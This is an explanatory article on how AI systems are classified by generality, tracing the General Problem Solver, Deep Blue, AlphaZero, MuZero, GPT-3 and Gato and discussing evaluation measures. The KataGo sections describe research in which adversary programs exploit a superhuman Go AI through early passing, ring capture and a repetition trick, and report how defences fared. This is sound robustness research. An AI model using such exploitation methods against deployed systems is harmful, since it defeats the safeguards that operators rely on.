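# Narrow, general and meta-learning AI systems: how AI is classified by generality

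## What is being classified: breadth, skill and the ability to learn new tasks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can perform. A chess program only plays chess, while a chatbot built on a large language model can translate a letter, write computer code and explain a tax form. Writers on the subject usually order such systems from narrow to general. Narrow AI systems are built or trained for one task or a clearly bounded set of tasks. General-purpose models are single trained models that perform many distinct tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained them for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, although definitions differ on which tasks, which people, and whether the system must also be able to learn new tasks. A few theorists extend the range to universal intelligence, which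 is ability measured over all computable environments, whether or not they matter to people.

How general a system is affects how people test and control it. Testers can hope to cover most of what a narrow system does, but they can only sample what a general one does. There is no single correct way to divide systems by generality. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) reviewed schemes for classifying AI systems and concluded that a scheme is good or bad only relative to some purpose. Some systems also train over many tasks so that they learn later tasks faster, which researchers call meta-learning or learning to learn. This may be a further stage past generality, or a separate property that even a fairly narrow system could have.

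### An early claim to generality

Researchers have tried to write one program for many subjects since the early years of AI. In 1957 Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology developed the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they described in the magazine Computers and Automation (1959). GPS grew out of their Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic using rules of thumb closely tied to that subject.

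GPS works on any problem that a programmer can express as objects and operators. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves; in a proof, the objects are theorems and the operators are rules of inference. The program compares the current object with the goal object and finds a difference. It then looks up which operators affect that kind of difference in a table and tries one. If the operator can't yet be applied, the program sets a subgoal of making it applicable and repeats the procedure. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this means-ends analysis and illustrated it with a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car reduces distance, but the car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

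In the worked example from logic, the program must turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". It first detects that R is on the wrong side and applies the rule that lets two joined statements swap places. It then finds an "if … then" where it needs an "or". The first rule it tries leads to a subgoal no easier than the current problem, so it drops that rule and picks another, which turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". Swapping P and Q then gives the target expression. With a different set of objects and operators, the same program can prove a trigonometric identity, (tan + cot) sin cos = 1, in a solution with 33 goals and subgoals.

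The three inventors of the General Problem Solver called it general because of its "factorization of problem-solving heuristics from subject matter", meaning that the search procedure stayed the same while the subject changed. Someone still had to supply the subject. In *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, Newell (1963) described the wide range of tasks as an aspiration and listed only two finished subjects, symbolic logic and the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. The common core of the program took up about 4,700 words of computer memory. Logic needed roughly 2,100 more and the puzzle 900, or a little under half and about a fifth of the size of the core. A programmer had to write these additions by hand, including the table of operators and the routines for comparing two objects.

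In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, written in 1986 in place of his unpublished 1971 Turing Award lecture, McCarthy judged GPS unsuccessful as a general problem solver. He argued that problems do not generally take the form of transforming one expression into another, and that most of the knowledge people use to solve them does not reduce to rules for such transformations. He did credit GPS as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the particular domain. He also complained more broadly that AI programs were hard to extend, because a small addition to the idea behind a program often forced a complete rewrite, beginning with the data structures.

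Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that the major early programs each showed that a machine could do a single hard task, such as chess, theorem-proving or symbolic integration. None of them could manage the supposedly trivial things that people call common sense. He named the resulting argument "power versus generality" and dated it to 1965–1975, when researchers turned to toy problems of everyday reasoning, such as how a monkey can get bananas that are out of reach. Expert systems came next, and drew their power from large amounts of knowledge about one domain. McCarthy illustrated what they lacked with MYCIN, a medical program that had many rules for inferring which bacterium is causing an illness but no way to express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body.

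### Strong, weak, narrow and general

The terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" come from a different argument. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer is a mind and literally understands things. He did not object to weak AI. He argued against strong AI with a thought experiment that became known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he understands none of them.

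Searle's argument does not depend on a program's breadth. His target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. The program was narrow by later standards, but its supporters still made the strong-AI claim for it. Searle held that his argument also applied to any other computer simulation of human mental phenomena, so in his view a program that could do everything a person can do would be no closer to having a mind than Schank's was.

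Later writers treated the two pairs of terms as synonyms anyway. Mökander and colleagues, reporting common usage, write of "narrow (or weak)" and "general (or strong)" AI. This causes some confusion, because "strong AI is impossible" can now be a claim about understanding or about the range of tasks that machines will master, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

"AGI" has two independent origins. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, could acquire and reason with general knowledge, and would be usable almost anywhere that an operation otherwise needs human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recount; Legg is one of their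 co-authors. He was suggesting a title for a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, remembers the title emerging from a discussion among several contributors, and credits the book, together with a conference series that began in 2006, with spreading the term. (He dates the book to 2005; Burnell and colleagues cite it as 2007.)

Of the two early definitions, Gubrud's is based on whether a system could replace human minds wherever they now do the work. The book's definition requires a system to solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and explicitly requires that it can learn to solve problems it had no knowledge of when it was created. Disputes over whether a current model "is AGI" often depend on whether the speaker's definition includes that last requirement.

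"Narrow AI" came into use as the antonym of "general AI". Goertzel defines a narrow system as one that a human typically has to reprogram or reconfigure if the context or specification of its task changes even a little. This definition is close to McCarthy's earlier complaint about AI programs.

### Peak skill, breadth and the cost of a new task

Everyday talk of "more general" or "more advanced" AI conflates three quantities that appear in the history above. Peak skill is the best performance a system reaches on any task. Breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches some stated level. The effort of adding a task is the amount of examples, computing or programmers' time needed to bring the system to a useful level on a new task. Newell's "power" is peak skill and his "generality" is mostly breadth, while McCarthy's remark about rewriting programs concerns the effort of adding a task.

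An example shows how breadth, skill and the ability to learn new tasks differ. Suppose testers give three unmodified systems the same five tasks. They then give each system a sixth task, which is new to all three, and 20 examples to learn from.

| Invented system | Task 1 | Tasks 2 to 5 (each) | New task 6, after 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 15% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 80% |

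System A has the highest peak skill on the original five tasks. If the pass mark is 50%, System B has the greatest breadth, because it passes five tasks while A passes one and C passes none. System C learns the new task most efficiently. Each system is the best on a different measure, so a buyer who asked only which was the most advanced would not get a useful answer.

The breadth ranking depends on the pass mark. If the mark is lowered to 40%, B and C tie; if it is raised to 90%, System A, the specialist, becomes the broadest of the three with a single pass. A claim about breadth therefore means little unless it states the pass mark. Average scores don't help much either, because they can hide an ability to learn new tasks. Over the first five tasks, B averages 70%, C 40% and A just under 20%, but after 20 examples C does better on the sixth task than B does on any task. If the sixth task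 were dangerous, a safety reviewer who had approved C because of its five poor scores would have missed its most important capability.

C's lead also depends on the budget of 20 examples, and with 20,000 B might well overtake it. The task must also be new to C. If C's developers had trained it on something very similar, the 80% would reflect that training more than quick learning. This is one reason why Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to use private, held-out tasks, which the system has not seen. The AI researcher François Chollet, who grades generalisation by how well a system handles situations its developers did not foresee, goes further and takes built-in knowledge and experience into account when measuring how efficiently a system gains skill. He calls this skill-acquisition efficiency.

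Goertzel called the language models of mid-2023 narrow, though he granted that their scope was broad compared with any individual human mind. He argued that their scope was limited to the kinds of task people had already given examples of on the internet, and that they could not carry what they had learned into very different contexts. A longer list of things a model can do is evidence of breadth, but it does not answer his argument. Tests on unfamiliar tasks might, and later models could do better or worse on them than those of 2023.

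### What the word "general" is attached to

People also apply "general" to different things, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another. The word may describe a trained model, meaning one fixed set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that handles many tasks. It may also describe a training method that developers can reuse on new subjects. Running the same method once on chess and once on medical scans produces two narrow systems, neither of which can do the other's task. The General Problem Solver (GPS) was closer to this second case, because it had a reusable core and a separate package for each subject.

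How much a method can represent is a poor guide to how much it will learn. McCarthy describes an early scheme by R. M. Friedberg in which the learner was a computer program, improved by random changes and testing. A program can represent any behaviour, so the scheme was completely general in principle, but it learned only how to move a single bit from one memory cell to another.

Third, the word can describe a whole system, meaning a model together with its tools and its harness, the software that manages the model's context, memory and tools while it works. A language model that is poor at long division becomes good at it once the harness includes a calculator. Burnell and colleagues favour evaluating the whole system because developers often do not disclose its inner workings, its parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the bare model would not reflect how the deployed product performs.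 They concede that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model then depends awkwardly on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. That seems acceptable when deciding whether to deploy a product, but it is a serious confound when asking whether the model itself has become more general, so a published score needs to come with a description of what was tested.

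### Learning to learn

In meta-learning, developers train a system on many tasks so that it learns later ones faster or better. Mökander and colleagues mention it as one of the lines of research meant to produce models that generalise across tasks. Loosely related ideas date from the 1950s and 1960s. McCarthy notes an early suggestion that the General Problem Solver (GPS) could work on the problem of improving itself.

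Researchers describe meta-learning as two nested loops. The slow outer loop shapes the learner across many tasks, and the fast inner loop is the learning that it then does within a single task. If the tasks are mazes, the outer loop adjusts a network over thousands of different mazes, and in the inner loop the network learns its way around a single maze. The developers draw the mazes from a population called the task distribution. Skill at learning new mazes may not carry over to learning anything else.

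In-context learning is adaptation to a task from examples or feedback in the model's input, with no change to its weights. Either in-context learning or ordinary retraining can serve as the inner loop, so System C might have reached its 80% by either method. If its makers retrained it on the 20 examples, they produced a different model, which somebody can test before release. If a user pasted the examples into the input, the weights are still the ones the reviewer approved, and the new skill lasts only as long as the examples, or something the system saved from them, remain in the input.

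## Deep Blue and AlphaZero: narrow systems and a reusable training method

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 the year before. No computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match under tournament rules. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess without studying any human games. The same training method also produced strong players of Go and of shogi, or Japanese chess.

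### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored each resulting position, and picked the move with the best score it could count on against good play. A method called alpha-beta pruning let it skip much of this work. Suppose the program has found that a knight move leaves it at least level, whatever the reply. If it then finds one reply to a bishop move that wins the bishop for nothing, it can drop the bishop move without checking the other replies, because the knight move is already better.

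People chose the criteria Deep Blue used to score positions. In their slides for Hot Chips, a conference on computer chips, the designers planned to include every evaluation term found in chess books and to add terms for every known weakness of chess computers. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, reported that 480 custom chess chips supplied most of the computing power. Each chip had its own circuits for generating moves and scoring positions. According to the slides, the whole machine averaged 200 million positions a second. Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) also credited Deep Blue's success to a database of grandmaster games and a strong emphasis on extending the search along selected lines.

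Deep Blue improved between the two matches partly because its engineers extensively revised the chip. It was narrow in Goertzel's sense, because they would have had to replace the scoring, the move generator and much of the hardware to make it play draughts.

### AlphaZero's training loop

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced the hand-built scoring with a neural network. The network takes in a board position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move and a number *v* that estimates the final result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). Its weights start at random, so its outputs are useless at first.

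Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from the current position, using a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation favors moves that the network assigns a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The share of visits that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's original set because the search looks ahead.

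AlphaZero plays both sides of the game in this way, choosing moves in proportion to their visits, until the rules end the game and give a result *z*. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, and the third discourages very large weights. Suppose the network rated a position at 0.2 and gave one move a 10% probability, but the search spent 60% of its visits on that move and the player won. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The update raises the position's rating and pushes the move's probability up towards 60%. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which provide better examples to learn from.

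Once trained, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, 1/2,500 of the rate that Deep Blue's designers claimed. It used its neural network to select the few lines worth examining.

### One method, three separate players

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. Each run consisted of 700,000 updates and used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Each trained copy then played a 100-game match against a leading program, with one minute per move.

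| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won–drawn–lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60–0–40 |

In Go, AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go-only program, that had far less training than the program eventually received. The comparison is still interesting because AlphaZero did not use the symmetry of the Go board. A Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could get eight training examples from each one. AlphaZero used a common method for several games, and chess lacks this symmetry. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, concludes that AlphaZero was the first program to show that a system can be both general and strong, which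 would mean that Newell's "power versus generality" need not be a choice between the two.

That conclusion is true only of the training method, not of any of the three players. The chess network's output covers 4,672 conceivable chess moves, while the Go network's covers the 361 points of the board plus a pass. The chess player cannot express a move in Go, and DeepMind's later Levels of AGI table accordingly lists AlphaZero as a narrow system, along with Deep Blue. Engineers would train a player for a fourth game from new random weights.

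They would also have to supply some things by hand. Silver and colleagues list the complete rules, a way to encode positions and moves as grids, a maximum game length, and the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much random exploration the program does. But AlphaZero learns for itself the kind of knowledge that programmers had to write into the General Problem Solver's table of operators.

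AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, needed less built-in knowledge of the rules. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, find the legal moves there, and check whether the game had ended. MuZero replaced these uses of the rules with a learned model, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). One part of the model turns the board or screen into an internal string of numbers. A second part takes that string and a candidate move, and predicts the next string and any immediate reward. A third predicts good moves and the eventual result. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as the predictions are accurate. The game still had to supply the results and the legal moves in the actual position, and engineers still chose how to encode the input. For chess,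 they included the last 100 positions so that the program could predict draws.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best system in 42 of them. Extra search kept improving MuZero's Go at up to 100 times the thinking time used in training, but in the Atari games the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute this to greater inaccuracy in the model that MuZero learned in place of the rules. The method also did not directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker. Humans still designed its learning rule, though later researchers have used machines to search for such learning rules.

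### Why chess skill misleads

People tend to take strong chess as a sign of a strong mind, and for human players the inference has some basis. The human brain did not evolve for chess, so a good player has to learn the game using memory, concentration and planning, which the same person can apply to a contract or a bridge design. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that humanity's ability to build moon rockets must come from a broad capacity to learn, since human ancestors built nothing much more complicated than a spear. Practice also affects chess skill, so how closely it tracks people's other abilities is an empirical question.

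The inference fails for Deep Blue because the machine did not acquire its skill through any broader capacity. Its designers put the skill there, so its play was good evidence of their abilities. AlphaZero is a harder case because it did learn. If Anyone Builds It advises judging generality by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows, and on that basis rates the algorithms behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, as more general than Deep Blue. This seems right about the algorithms, but the AlphaZero that played Stockfish had already finished learning. It had needed 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

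### What narrowness makes easy

Narrow systems like these are unusually easy to evaluate because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Testers don't have to argue about whether an answer was helpful or a summary was fair. They can have two programs play each other and use the results of many such games to compute Elo ratings. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will beat the other.

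A chess program is also simpler to control, because its operator can list every action it will ever be able to take. AlphaZero's software sets the probability of every illegal move to zero before it selects a move, so it cannot break the rules even if its network is badly wrong. But testers can't list every situation a program might face. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a program's record in ordinary games covers only the positions that ordinary opponents bring about.

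### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

KataGo, an open-source Go program released in 2019, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose to attack it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, which stayed fixed during the attack. The adversary trained by playing KataGo instead of itself, and it used KataGo's network to predict replies when it searched ahead. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so training started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones.

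The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

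A second round of training produced an adversary that exploits a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers this estimate only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

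Looking further ahead helped KataGo only partly. The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. At 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and human amateurs beat the adversary, so no single rating can rank them all correctly. The agreed score that makes narrow systems easy to evaluate is an average of results against the usual opponents, and here it did not reveal KataGo's weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving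 the bot a nine-stone head start.

So even within Go, we can't infer a program's abilities from those of a person who plays equally well. KataGo can miss a surrounded group, which we would expect a person at its level to notice. ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled ladders, a pattern taught to novices, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). The paper studies solvers, programs that can prove the outcome of some local positions with a tree of moves and replies. Such a proof is stricter evidence than a win rate, but proofs of this kind for a whole game of Go are out of reach.

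Every blunder KataGo made was a legal move, so its operators never lost control over what it could do. A fixed set of actions limits the kinds of damage a system can cause, but it doesn't ensure that the system chooses sensibly among those actions. Wang and colleagues name automated trading and self-driving vehicles as narrow applications where a similar blind spot would have worse consequences than a lost game.

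### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which at its lowest point won none of 50 games against KataGo with only light search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

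In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. They argued that Go should be a favourable case for defence because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the ring attack is simple enough to explain to a novice.

| Defence | Result of a newly trained attack |
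|---|---|
| Practice from hand-picked ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Adversary won 56% at 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine alternating rounds of training attacker and defender | Adversary won 42% at 65,536 positions per move |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | Adversary won 78% at 65,536 positions per move |

All three attacks in the table were variants of the ring. They look similar to a human, but a network that had learned to handle one did not reliably handle the next. Against the December 2023 version of KataGo, the team also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The adversary that used this trick won 91% of its games at 512 positions per move, and its training took 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

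The defences did protect against known, fixed attacks with little compute, and they increased the compute needed for new ones. One adversary won 81% of its games against the network from the alternating rounds when that network searched 512 positions per move, but 4% when it searched 4,096. Wang and colleagues had suggested that much more training of this kind might make attacks require too much compute to be practical, and the results up to May 2024 do not rule that out.

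Since the transformer failed in the same way as KataGo's usual design, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself may never reach the positions it misjudges, because nothing in training leads its opponent to steer towards them. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that have worked in poker and in the board game Stratego, but they did not test either on Go.

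## GPT-3 and Gato: one model for many tasks

DeepMind used the same training method for each game AlphaZero played, but each game needed a new network. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a single network that could translate, answer trivia questions and do simple arithmetic without being retrained for each task. Two years later DeepMind's Gato used one network to chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

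### How predicting text gives one model many uses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training runs it over text that people have written and adjusts its weights so that the actual next token becomes more probable. For a text of L tokens, s₁ to s_L, training tries to raise the sum

log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(s_L | s₁, …, s_{L−1})

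Each term is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a token, given the tokens before it. The term is about −1.39 for a probability of 25%, about −0.69 for 50%, and zero for 100%.

Predicting the next word is a single task, but the text covers almost every subject. Predicting the word after "The capital of Peru is" requires some geography, and predicting the next line of a computer program requires knowledge of the programming language. When a French sentence follows its English original, the model does better if it can translate. Nobody has to label these as separate tasks or write a table of operators for each, as the programmers of the General Problem Solver did. A user can call on any of these skills by typing text whose likely continuation is the answer.

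A language model can handle many tasks partly because it can produce any text, and text can express a chess move, a diagnosis or a working program.

### GPT-3: new tasks without retraining

Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained its weights further on examples of one task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, objected that this took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for every new task, whereas people can usually pick up a language task from a short instruction or a couple of examples. They also suspected that fine-tuned models exploited accidental patterns in their narrow training data, so that their scores exaggerated their skill.

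GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its weights on every input. The team kept the weights fixed and described each task in the model's input, in three ways:

- Zero-shot: an instruction and no examples.
- One-shot: an instruction and one worked example.
- Few-shot: as many examples as fit in the input, typically 10 to 100.

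GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot, without looking anything up. The few-shot score was the best reported under those conditions, even counting fine-tuned models. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 out of 100 in the same three settings, measured by word overlap with the correct answers. Its predecessor had scored 55, more than 35 points behind the best system, and GPT-3 closed most of that gap.

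GPT-3 struggled with other tests, including ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, and the reading tests RACE and QuAC. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports that GPT-3 also did not beat models trained specifically for two more tests, SuperGLUE and SQuAD2.

Brown and colleagues also trained a series of smaller models and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size, so larger models seemed to benefit more from the examples. They described this as meta-learning, with the original training as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop, although they had not set out to train the model on a collection of learning problems.

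GPT-3's developers left open whether the model learned a new task from the examples or recognised one it had met in training. Recognising tasks would be evidence of breadth, like System B's in the earlier invented example, while learning them would put GPT-3 closer to System C. The developers tested it on tasks unlikely to appear in its training text, such as using a made-up word after a single definition, and it showed some proficiency. They also searched for test questions that had leaked into the training text. The leaks had little effect on most tests, but the developers withheld or flagged a few results that might have been inflated.

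### Gato: from text to action

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) applied next-token training to actions. Gato's software turns all its data into tokens. It splits text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, converts button presses into whole numbers, and rounds the force on a robot's joint to one of 1,024 values. It cuts images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The network, which has about 1.2 billion parameters, learns to predict the text and actions in the sequence, but not the images.

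Most of Gato's training sequences were recordings of other programs. A specialist agent had learned each simulated task by trial and error, and Gato learned to imitate that agent. Control tasks such as games and robotics made up 85% of the training mix, and text and captioned images made up the rest. To run Gato on a control task, the software first feeds it part of a successful demonstration to identify the task. The software then adds the current observation and converts Gato's output tokens into button presses or motor commands.

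Gato trained on 604 tasks. Reed and colleagues scored the control tasks on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the specialist's level, and Gato passed 50% on more than 450 of them, about three quarters of the total. The count depends heavily on the threshold. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Gato passed 50% on 44 of its 45 training tasks and 80% on 35, but 90% on only three.

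Gato also did worse at Atari games than a more specialized model. It reached the average human score on 23 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari reached it on 44 of 51. Reed and colleagues thought a larger Gato would do better, but they had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time. Gato's chat replies were often superficial or factually wrong.

The team tested transfer to new tasks by leaving four tasks out of the training data. They had hoped to teach Gato these tasks through demonstrations in its input, as with GPT-3, but the demonstrations were too long for its window of 1,024 tokens. Instead, they fine-tuned a smaller version, with 364 million parameters, on a limited number of demonstrations. They then compared the effects of different kinds of earlier training.

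| Held-out task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All data helped most; images and text alone gave no benefit |
| Simulated robot assembly | All data helped most; images and text alone made the result worse |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Data from the same 3D world helped as much as all data; images and text alone also helped |
| Atari boxing | None helped; a network with no earlier training seemed to do better |

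So earlier training helped when it resembled the new task, and could do harm when it did not. Reed and colleagues suspect that boxing gained nothing because its screen looks so different from the other data. The full-size Gato did better on a real robot. In its training data, red blocks always went onto blue ones, and the team fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours to record. It succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. The new task closely resembled one Gato already knew, and adding simulated demonstrations also improved its result.

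Later agents took the same approach. *RoboCat* (2023) describes an agent that controlled several kinds of robot arm and could be fine-tuned to a new task with 100 to 1,000 demonstrations. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) adapted a model already trained on text and images to manipulation, navigation, video games and operating a screen. The resulting agent succeeded 83% of the time in a simulated test of picking up objects in unfamiliar rooms, and it matched or beat specialist systems on various tests.

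GPT-3 and Gato are both old by the standards of 2026. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the research organisation METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. General-purpose models are now ordinary commercial products, and European law regulates them as a separate category.

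### What changes for evaluation

Unlike AlphaZero's developers, GPT-3's developers could not have listed in advance the tasks people would give it. They tested it on more than two dozen existing datasets and some tasks of their own, a sample of its uses chosen partly by which datasets were available.

A model's score also depends on how it is tested. GPT-3 gained seven points on TriviaQA when its input included more examples, with no change to its weights. A low zero-shot score may reflect a misunderstood instruction. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, which even a person could find ambiguous without a sample of the format. The run-time setup also affects scores. Reed and colleagues got better results from Gato when they added a memory mechanism at run time that it had never used in training.

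Averages are a further problem, because two models with the same average can fail in quite different places. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give the case of one system that fails only on trivial tasks and another that fails only on the hardest. They propose looking at ψ(h), the success rate at each level of difficulty h, and measuring how widely a system's successes are spread around their average difficulty h̄:

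S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

They measure generality as 1/S, so a system scores well if it succeeds on easy tasks and fails consistently beyond some difficulty. But a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond scores about 3.5, while one that does the same up to difficulty 4 scores about 0.43, even though it can do everything the first can and more. The score describes how orderly a system's failures are, and it is hard to interpret without a separate measure of how difficult a task the system can manage.

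### Rating tasks by what they demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, try to supply such figures and use them to predict success on new tasks. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it combines. For example, ten easy additions marked as one item are harder to get entirely right than a single addition, but they need no more skill at arithmetic. In an example from the 2025 preprint, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

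The team wrote a rubric for each scale and had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters. The team then ran 15 language models on all the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, excluding questions that demand more on some other scale. Abilities and demands are therefore on the same scale. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands more on the second scale than the model's ability.

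This helps explain why one mid-sized model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 90.5% on one test that supposedly measures mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another. The second test demands far more reasoning, with some ratings of 4 and 5 where the first has 2 or less. By Zhou and colleagues' criteria, none of the 20 benchmarks measured everything it claimed to measure and nothing else. Success on a test of medical calculation, for instance, depended mostly on finding the relevant details in a long text.

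For each model, the team trained a simple statistical program to predict the model's chance of success on a question from the question's ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They measured the program's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Questions to predict | Rating-based predictor (average AUROC) |
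|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the predictor's training | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 |

The team fine-tuned a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It did as well as the rating-based predictor on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped further on new benchmarks. The rating-based predictor's percentages were also close to actual success rates, differing by about one point on average for familiar tasks and four for new benchmarks.

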